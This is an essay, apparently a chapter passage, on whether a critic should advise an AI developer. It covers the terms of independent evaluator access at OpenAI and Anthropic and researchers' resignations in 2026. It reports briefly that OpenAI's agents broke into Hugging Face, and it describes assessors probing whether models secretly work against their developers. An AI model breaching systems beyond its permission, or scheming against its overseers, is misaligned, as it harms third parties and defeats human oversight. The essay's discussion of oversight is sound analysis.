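The pledge ended early. Philip Morris made a final payment of $140 million in late 2023, according to Richardson, the head of an anti-smoking campaign (*Name Change Doesn’t Change the Facts*, 2024). In May 2024 the Foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking, and its leaders promised not to "accept or seek" tobacco money (Tobacco Tactics, *New STOP report looks at the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s rebrand*). The WHO still refused to work with the organization because it was operating on Philip Morris's money (WHO, *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change*, 2024).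 The organization is funded mostly by investments it built with that money (Tobacco Tactics, *Global Action to End Smoking*). A year after the name change, its chief executive had left suddenly and its latest tax return showed no new large donors, according to a critical brief from STOP (*Global Action to End Smoking Tax Return Suggests Business as Usual*, 2025).

The refusals may have deprived smokers of some useful research, but governments and charities could pay for such studies without Philip Morris. Feld has no substitute for Larkfield, because only the company can show her its draft. She can also turn down the fee, which removes the objection that mattered most to the deans. The warning about terms still applies to her. If Larkfield accepts comments on wording but tells reviewers not to discuss whether the company should be in charge of the document, it has limited them to harm reduction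 in much the way Philip Morris limited its grantees.

### Which advice qualifies

Advice best fits the conditions when it removes a specific danger that customers hardly notice. Feld's definition does this. Helping Larkfield stop thieves from copying its model, or closing the sort of gap that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring, would also do it, as long as the company doesn't use the fix as a reason to build something more dangerous sooner.

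Pratt's biological weapons test is only partly harm reduction. If he finds that the model gives dangerous help and Larkfield fixes it, the model is safer. But harm reduction makes an activity safer when it would go ahead anyway, as a needle exchange does for heroin use, and Larkfield has promised not to release the model until Pratt clears it. His work would be closer to harm reduction if he reported the dangers he found and left the decision to release with someone accountable for it.

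Lind's reliability work might count as harm reduction, but she would need to estimate how much extra use it brings in and what Larkfield will do with the revenue. Knowing that the work prevents accidents helps her estimate r, but not g. If she can't get even a rough figure, she can say only that she hopes to reduce harm.

Some advice is called harm reduction but does not reduce harm. An ethicist may do honest and skilful work helping Larkfield explain its values to hospitals, or telling it which safety promises will reassure a Senate committee. But the model is as dangerous as before, so r is zero, and if the work wins Larkfield even one more customer, total harm goes up.

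## What does refusing to advise achieve?

Feld's correction would probably make Larkfield's model a little safer. If she refuses to offer it, she gives up that benefit, so she needs some idea of what refusing would achieve.

### Reasons for saying no

People refuse for at least five reasons, and a refusal can succeed on one of them while failing on the rest.

- Feld may want to keep her integrity, which here means acting in line with her deepest convictions. A refusal does this as soon as she sends it, whatever Larkfield does next.
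- She may want to withhold help, which works only if Larkfield can't get equally good help from someone else.
- She may want to tell the public that a competent person thinks the company is in the wrong. For that she has to refuse openly, and somebody has to notice.
- She may want to join a collective stand. Her own refusal might do nothing, but forty of them could leave Larkfield without a reviewer anyone respects.
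- She may want to stay free to criticise and to propose bigger changes, which is partly why Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher favour outside work. If she never signs the confidentiality agreement, she can write what she likes, and she has no future invitation to protect.

Researchers who refuse to advise withhold help even when it would prevent some harm today, because they think some kinds of help are wrong, or unwise in the long run. This differs from harm reduction, as practiced by someone who runs a needle exchange because they think fewer infections are worth the association with heroin.

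Refusing also requires less than active opposition. A conscientious objector refuses to fight, but he doesn't have to sabotage the railway that carries other soldiers to the front. Feld could turn Larkfield down and go back to teaching without trying to stop anyone.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist in poor health who can't find work. He has small children, and the family is under strain because his wife has to work to support them all. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't take it because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist replies that he isn't keen on them either, but the research will go on without George. If George declines, the job will go to a man who has no scruples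 and will probably push the work forward faster.

Under utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever has the best overall results, George should obviously take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, and he was sure that it wasn't obvious.

Williams objected to the idea that George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself. On that view, George has a duty to take a job he finds abhorrent just because a keener candidate would otherwise take it. Williams thought this treats George's opposition to weapons as one more preference to add to the total. He argued that people build their lives around a few commitments like this one, and that it is absurd to expect George to set his aside whenever somebody else's plans change the total. Williams called that demand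 an attack on George's integrity, because it cuts him off from the convictions behind his actions.

Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs other considerations. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

Many readers have felt that George is being morally self-indulgent, avoiding wrongdoing himself while other people bear the consequences. Williams replied in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976) that the charge fits a person whose real concern is his picture of himself. Someone who gives a beggar money because he enjoys being generous may be self-indulgent, but not someone who gives it because the beggar is hungry. George can refuse because of what nerve gas does to people, without thinking about his own virtue. For Williams, a person shows integrity when he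 acts on what he cares about most, and integrity is not itself a motive.

That is a good defence of George's character, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. If the rival finishes the gas two years sooner, George's having had the right thoughts doesn't help its victims. And if George cares most about nobody being gassed, taking the job and working slowly may fit his own convictions better than refusing.

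Williams's argument allows Feld to treat her convictions as more than one entry in a calculation, but it doesn't imply that she should refuse. George would be helping to make weapons, whereas Feld would be removing a danger. She objects to Larkfield mainly because it puts people at risk, and her correction would reduce that risk. If she still can't bring herself to help, she must also object to working with such a company at all, which can be a deep and sincere conviction. But Williams's reply doesn't justify her refusal if she notices that she is mainly looking forward to telling her friends about it.

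### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is going wrong. Exit means leaving, as a customer does when she changes brands, while voice means complaining and trying to change the organisation.

When critics leave an organisation, the pressure on it to improve can weaken. When lorries began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the customers who cared most about bad service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries, and the railways stayed bad. An AI developer whose most worried researchers all resign could likewise face less internal criticism and become more reckless.

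The threat of leaving, though, can make a complaint stronger. Managers have little reason to listen to someone who can't go, or to someone who will go whatever they do. They have more reason to listen if she would be hard to replace and they know what would persuade her to stay. (This is presumably why Turner wanted Jeff Dean to threaten to resign from Google over its Pentagon contract.)

Hirschman was scathing about people who never carry out the threat to leave, such as officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in President Lyndon Johnson's administration. Johnson reportedly greeted one of them as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The arrangement let the official feel he had done his duty and the president feel he had heard both sides, while the bombing continued. Hirschman added that the worse an organisation behaves, the more its unhappy members believe they must stay to prevent something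 worse. A safety researcher at an AI developer could keep reasoning this way until a catastrophe happened.

Feld isn't yet involved with Larkfield, so refusing would put little pressure on it. Larkfield would only have to email another researcher. Her threat to leave would be stronger after two or three reviews, if the staff had come to rely on her corrections. Refusing also wouldn't protect her from Larkfield's model, which could harm her whether or not she had read the draft. Hirschman thought that people who leave an organisation over a public harm have good reason to keep fighting it from outside, because leaving doesn't let them escape the harm.

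### Five experts out of eight

Suppose Larkfield invites eight well-known experts, including Feld, to join a new advisory board. It needs at least five of them, so the board fails if four or more refuse. Feld's refusal therefore changes the outcome only if exactly three of the other seven refuse. If fewer do, the board goes ahead without her, and if more do, it fails even if she accepts.

If each of the others refuses with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that exactly three refuse is

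35 × p³ × (1 − p)⁴

where 35 is the number of ways to pick three people out of seven. If p is 0.3, this comes to about 23%. If p is 0.05, it is about 0.4%, or one chance in 280. A lone refusal therefore has a fair chance of mattering where refusing is common and hardly any where it is rare. Unfortunately for Feld, a field where almost nobody refuses is also the one where she might most want to make a difference.

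Coordination makes Feld's refusal much more likely to be decisive. Suppose p is still 0.05, but three of the other experts have promised to refuse and Feld believes them. If she joins them, the board is certain to fail, and her refusal is decisive unless one of the remaining four also refuses. The chance that it is decisive therefore rises from 0.4% to 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

It is hardest to get the first three experts to promise to refuse, because each might give up an advisory seat for nothing if nobody follows. They can avoid this with a pledge that takes effect only when four people have signed it. Until then the pledge binds nobody, so a nervous expert can sign first.

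Larkfield could respond by inviting a ninth expert, or by deciding that a board of four is big enough. A pledge therefore has to cover most of the people whose names would give the board credibility, not only those on the first list. The deans who turned down Philip Morris's foundation came close to this, because they spoke for so many leading schools of public health. Even a successful boycott would leave Larkfield with its model, but without a board or whatever good advice the board might have given.

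### The physicist who left Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944 to help build the atomic bomb. He had persuaded himself that the Allies needed one to deter Hitler from using his. By the end of the year he had learned that the Germans had given up on theirs, and he asked to leave. Security officers accused him of planning to give secrets to the Soviet Union. They let him go after he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and he returned to England that Christmas.

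Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project in late 1944 made no visible difference to the bomb. Thousands of others kept working on it, and American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following August. Because he had promised to keep quiet, his leaving didn't warn anyone either. At the time, it achieved little beyond letting him stop doing work he thought was wrong.

Rotblat's influence came later, after he had moved into medical physics. In the 1950s he helped show that the fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test was much more dangerous than officials had admitted. In 1955 he chaired the press conference that launched Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein's manifesto against nuclear war. Two years later he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War could discuss arms control in private. Many historians think these meetings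 helped prepare the way for the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and some later treaties. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

Some of his colleagues stayed and argued from inside. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited site before using it on Japan. In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected about seventy signatures on a petition to President Truman, who apparently never saw it. A panel of senior scientists, including the head of Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, told the government they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb.

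Like Rotblat, the dissenters who stayed failed to stop the bomb, but they kept their influence after the war. Szilard and others helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946. Eugene Rabinowitch, who had helped write the Franck committee's report, co-founded Pugwash with Rotblat. Rotblat's record gave him unusual moral authority, but his achievements came mainly from forty years of organising. His career offers Feld little encouragement if she refuses and then does nothing else.

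In 1985 Rotblat wrote about why others with similar doubts had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers.

### Four resignations in 2026

Four people who left AI developers in 2026 also publicly explained why. As employees, they gave up far more than Feld would, and they received more press attention than a philosopher would for declining to read a document.

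Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI working on how it built and priced its models. She resigned in February on the day it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Quits Over Ads, Warns ChatGPT Heading Down Facebook Path*, she feared the company could use what it knew about people's illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs to manipulate them, though she didn't think the ads were immoral in themselves. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's promises but thought the revenue would give it strong reasons to break them later.

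Hitzig also suggested alternatives, listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*. For example, business customers could subsidise everyone else, or an independent body could have real power over how the company uses people's data. OpenAI kept the ads. In October, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa were analysing who saw them on the free and low-cost versions (*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, 2026).

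Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in the same week. He warned in his letter that "the world is in peril" and said he had often seen how hard it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. His letter worried many readers, but it contained no demand that Anthropic could meet or reject, so it's hard to tell whether it changed anything there.

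Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he at first meant only to leave, thinking "I can't be part of this anymore". Then he decided to warn people too, and one of his posts drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. He wanted the companies to coordinate, perhaps by pausing improvements to their models' abilities.

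Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Their ideas included a compulsory kill switch, a select committee and a ban on superintelligence. But House leaders showed little sign of hurry, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections.

In October, Coxon testified to the New York City Council at its speaker's request. He said humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. The council was considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines and another that would require outside checks on some AI systems before anyone could deploy them in the city (Cattan and Nahmias, 2026, *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon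 to testify at NYC hearing on AI*).

It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months before he resigned, and senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI about the breach in the week of his resignation, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits him with uniting three senators behind a federal safety bill, but most of its evidence is the timing.

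The same article is more convincing about why people listened to him. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings since 2023, and Congress had done nothing. This time Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning its models, publicly agreed with Coxon within hours and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's defenders couldn't easily dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee when a senior current one was saying much the same. His exit seems to have drawn attention partly because others who shared his concerns had stayed.

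David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's model releases and helped write its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release. In an essay on 3 October, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and then fixing their problems makes regular failures inevitable, and that the failures are growing. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also wanted the companies to use what other dangerous industries already know, and to develop new science for making sure that models behave well when nobody is looking.

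OpenAI replied that it already pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. It had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra five days before Robinson's essay came out, and Altman had already promised to let outside evaluators in, so Robinson can't take credit for either. His essay may have strengthened the case for such measures, but no one can yet trace a specific change to it.

### Pressure from outside

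80,000 Hours helps people find jobs at AI companies, but by late 2026 it was also calling for more pressure on them. Wiblin wants more employees to object loudly and sometimes quit publicly. He also wants more investigative journalists, more experts to explain exactly what the companies are doing wrong, and more campaigners to publicize it. One of his reasons is that there often won't be time to wait for governments to pass laws.

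He thinks this pressure works because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and because managers are scared that their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to hire and keep people. Wiblin calls the track record "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort behind it. That is a judgement rather than a count of successes, but Anthropic's promise to rewrite part of its draft bill after public criticism supports it.

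If he is right, outsiders influence a developer largely through the people who work there. An open letter from Feld might have no direct effect on Larkfield's executives, but it could worry them if thirty of their engineers admired her work. The engineers wouldn't hear about a private refusal.

How much recruits care also matters. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Respondents ranked what they looked for in a job, said where they had applied, and then said how they felt about their work serving purposes such as military use or invading people's privacy. If someone had applied to a company involved in something that concerned them, the researchers gave examples and asked for their thoughts.

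Students ranked pay first of the six listed considerations, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns last, at 5.01. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Among those who had applied to a company linked to something that concerned them, only 55% said the information made them less likely to apply there. Some students were frightened of unemployment, and one would take "an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless. Others commonly argued that somebody else would do the job anyway.

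Abdalla and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to represent computing students in general, and their list of companies leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the results suggest that a developer has little to fear from most new graduates. It probably has more to fear from experienced researchers, who are harder to replace and can usually find another job.

The students also misjudged one another. For example, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field as a whole felt that way. If the experts on Larkfield's list make the same mistake, Feld might assume that each of the others has a 5% chance of refusing when the real figure is 30%. She would put her chance of being decisive at 0.4% when it is really 23%, and she might accept a seat because she thought refusing was pointless. She could avoid that mistake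 by asking the other seven what they intend to do.

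## On what terms can an opponent advise without endorsing?

The terms in Larkfield's email to Feld were $4,000, a confidential draft and her name in the acknowledgements, but she can ask for different ones. Good terms can remove some of the dangers of helping, though no contract would give Larkfield the right to release its model or stop every stranger from assuming that Feld approves of the company. Each term deals with a different danger, so Feld should work out what she is worried about before she bargains.

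### What each term is for

If Larkfield controls what Feld can publish, it can announce that a well-known critic reviewed its document and leave out that it rejected nine of her ten comments. A right to publish her comments prevents this. She could agree to wait until the final version is out, as long as she can warn a regulator sooner if she finds something dangerous.

By then many people may have seen her name and drawn their own conclusions, so she should also state her disagreement in advance. She might ask Larkfield to print a sentence noting that disagreement wherever it thanks her. If Larkfield refuses, it probably wanted to use her name as an endorsement.

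That sentence won't appear in a sales pitch or in testimony to a Senate committee, so she also needs control over the use of her name. She should ask to approve each use, including descriptions like "a leading critic" that would identify her to anyone in the field. Otherwise she may have to correct people's impressions afterwards, as METR did in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which explains that METR had only piloted some informal procedures in its earlier work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

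Turning down fees and shares protects the adviser's judgement and gives other people more reason to trust it. But wanting to be invited back, or coming to like Larkfield's staff, could still bias her.

Access to staff and systems protects Feld from having to rely on what Larkfield chooses to show her. With only the draft, she can improve a definition but can't tell whether the model follows it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". But access conflicts with the right to publish, because the more Feld sees, the more Larkfield will want her to keep secret. One conversation with someone who trains the model on the document could be enough for her, while Pratt would need far more access to test for biological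 weapons.

If Larkfield answers each recommendation in writing, Feld can find out whether her advice changes anything. American law has a similar requirement. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. Larkfield could answer Feld in a page or two, which would take an afternoon. If it won't do that, it is unlikely to spend a month acting on her advice.

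Finally, Feld should decide before she starts what would make her leave, because after three friendly drafts she will find reasons to stay for a fourth. Sullivan set himself such a condition in South Africa with his two-year deadline. Feld could write down that she will stop if Larkfield ignores her serious comments in two successive drafts, and give a copy to a colleague who would remind her of it. She must also be free to say that she has left and why, or people will assume she finished the job.

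### What OpenAI agreed to in November

The best evidence of which terms a developer will accept comes from the assessors, who have much more bargaining power than one philosopher. The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September.

Apollo will examine four claims, all about whether models secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI will give it relevant code and training data and let it query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI can withhold things because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because they look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although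 Apollo can suggest names.

If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that assessors can ask to talk to more people. But most employees with bad news would keep quiet, because they would have to let OpenAI know they wanted to share it, weeks after the company fired three researchers in a dispute over contact with outsiders.

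Apollo's publication terms are better. In the announcement thezvi quotes, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo considers its freedom to explain these limits essential to the deal, though it thinks a truly independent assessment needs an employee's level of access. Readers will at least know when something is missing, but they may have to take Apollo's conclusions on trust.

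The other three have different jobs. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes that this scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to judge how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

In many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. This is partly ordinary security, since anyone who handles unreleased models could leak or steal them. But OpenAI could also use its approval power to keep out a known opponent like Feld, unless the contract limits its reasons for rejecting people.

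OpenAI defends the agreements by saying that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says it is opening some of its most sensitive tools and models. Korbak, one of the researchers it fired, calls Altman's original promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. Ahmad and Korbak could both be right, because OpenAI is showing outsiders a good deal but much less than Altman promised. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which is the most important gap for someone with Feld's objections.

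### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic has gone further with one evaluator, METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories the two sides defined in advance, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports.

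METR had to accept confidentiality agreements that bar its team from sharing its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic also withholds the architecture of its models, partly because evaluators may work for its competitors too.

Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Only METR is in the top one, and the others get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the bottom tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

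| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | What the developer can keep back | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk staff do | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Findings without approval, after narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one report | Most things beyond that chapter | Only what Anthropic approves |
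| Apollo at OpenAI | Material relevant to four claims | Anything covered by its technical, security or property exceptions | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run | Anything outside the agreed access | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests | Models and researchers it hasn't approved | Findings, but none about internal-only models |
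| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings during training | Limits are vague | Some findings as the work proceeds |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best in the table for an outsider who wants to speak freely, and it seems to have got them partly by bargaining. According to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, but Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. Feld has less to bargain with, since Larkfield can email her colleague instead. If several reviewers asked for the same terms, Larkfield would find it harder to refuse.

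Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". A bigger difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whose regulator has the force of law, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR could publish a finding that a model is too dangerous to release, but it couldn't stop the release. Even METR's terms would therefore not answer Feld's objection if it is that nobody outside the company can say no.

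### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture in September to evaluate its models from inside. Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years on expanding this work. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. For now it pays Accenture directly, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

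On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than a hundred AI researchers published a letter saying that, at a minimum, independent evaluators shouldn't be owned or governed by AI companies, do other significant business with them, or take payment that depends on their findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so it seems to fail the second condition. Feld's flat fee would meet all three, which suggests that the $4,000 is among the smaller problems with Larkfield's offer.

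METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. It can afford this because other donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Even so, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying another company, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire said no. Turning down that much money is good evidence of independence, but Goodfire might still hope for another offer.

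### Carlsmith's shares

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, but its employees can. Carlsmith accepted his shares when he joined to work on Claude's constitution.

He negotiated his freedom to write before he started. Anthropic has to approve anything he publishes specifically about his work there. He can write what he likes about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the company's communications staff informally updated. He still expected confidentiality, social pressure and lack of time to restrict him somewhat, and said that if he couldn't write as he wanted, he would see it as a strong reason to leave. These terms are generous for an employee, but they would suit Feld badly because she would need Larkfield's permission to write about her work there, the subject she would know most about.

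The shares caused more argument. A reader of his announcement thought that someone who evaluates Claude's character should, as a basic precaution, not stand to lose a fortune if he decides that more training is unsafe. Another Anthropic employee replied that he holds shares and doesn't notice them affecting him when he argues for things that would cost the company money. A reader answered, reasonably, that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that he was biased, but thought his friends, his status and his secure job influenced him far more than the share price. Someone else pointed out that this is a reason to guard against those biases too, not a reason to take the shares.

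An employee who holds shares in the company may persuade colleagues more easily to give up money for safety, because he would lose money too. Outsiders would still wonder how the shares had affected his judgement.

Carlsmith accepted that the conflict of interest is real and that refusing the shares would largely remove it. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could give some of it away, and he wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children. He wasn't sure what rule would be best for everyone, since paying safety staff less than other engineers might drive good people away from safety work. He decided to take the shares for now, arrange his finances so that he could comfortably lose them, and give them up later if he changed his mind.

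The answer is unusually honest, but disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't reduce it. "For now" is also weak protection, because shares get harder to give up as they become more valuable. A plan to donate them doesn't solve the problem either, since someone who wants to give a lot to charity also wants the price to rise. A better precaution would be to set, before the shares are worth much, the conditions on which he would give them up. Feld can avoid the conflict entirely by forgoing $4,000.

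### Advice for everyone

Feld could also avoid most of the negotiation by publishing her advice. She could write an article explaining why every developer should define who counts as the company. This would need no confidentiality agreement, and Larkfield's rivals could use the article too. Larkfield might still cite it, but readers could check what she wrote.

Or she could advise the people who might restrain Larkfield. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign over OpenAI's restructuring, used public information in its September update to assess whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to state attorneys general. It argued that those promises covered the kind of decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack, such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model. California's attorney general sued OpenAI two months later, though he may well have done so anyway. Advice like this lends a developer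 very little legitimacy, because it treats the decision as one for public officials.

An opponent who helped government testers would be working for the public rather than the company, and might still see private material. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American and British bodies that test advanced AI. But a government test can also help a company's reputation. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* noted of an earlier agreement that an official "stamp of approval" would help OpenAI win trust.

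METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an adviser loses without private access. For a pilot review in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider with only the public version would have had none of this. METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on private evidence, so readers can tell which ones they can't check.

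Feld would also lose something, though less. She has seen two pages of a seventy-page draft and found a serious mistake. The other sixty-eight may contain more, and if she waits for the published version, Larkfield may already have trained a model on them. Although publishing works well for faults that any developer might share, it is a poor way to address those she could find only by reading the draft.

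### Feld answers the email

She has three weeks to decide, and she could do it by asking five questions in this order:

1. Is the wrong continuing?
2. What would my advice change?
3. Whose purposes does it serve?
4. What will Larkfield use my name for?
5. Can I leave and speak?

If the wrong is over, the researcher has little reason to fear complicity. If it continues, she needs a good reason to help, and that has to come from the second and third answers. Even excellent terms can't justify advice that does no good, so she should find out whether anyone will read her comments before negotiating how her name is used.

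Suppose Feld asks the employee what "Larkfield" is supposed to mean, and he says nobody had noticed the gap. The company trains its model directly on the document. Feld thinks the wrong is continuing, because Larkfield plans to release a more powerful model in the spring. She phones two earlier reviewers, and one tells her Larkfield delayed a release by two weeks to deal with his criticism. Her correction would protect the public from a few executives and attract hardly any customers. Larkfield agrees not to name or describe her, to answer each comment within sixty days, and to let her publish her comments once the document is out.

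She should accept. She declines the fee, writes down when she would stop, and still testifies for a law that would close Larkfield. If the published document lacks the definition, she will say so.

Now suppose the employee says the executives are still arguing about who counts as Larkfield, and that reviewers should leave the passage on that question alone. He wants Feld to help make the model sound warmer. The earlier reviewers received thank-you notes but never learned what happened to their comments. Larkfield plans to send a Senate committee a list of everyone it consulted, and the agreement would forbid Feld from ever discussing the review.

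Her opinion of Larkfield's founding hasn't changed and the wrong continues, but this time she should refuse. Her advice would not reduce the danger, and it would help sell the product and support the company's case against regulation. She should refuse publicly if she can, so that people notice her absence from the list.

Because Feld found the mistake before she signed anything, she can point it out in the same email that turns down Larkfield's review, and then write her article for everyone else.

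The decision is harder when the answers are mixed. For example, Larkfield might be eager to fix its mistakes but insist on thanking her by name. She can still send the correction she already has and decline the rest. If she has good reason to think the other sixty-eight pages contain something just as dangerous, she should probably accept, but only if she can publish her disagreement on the day her name appears.
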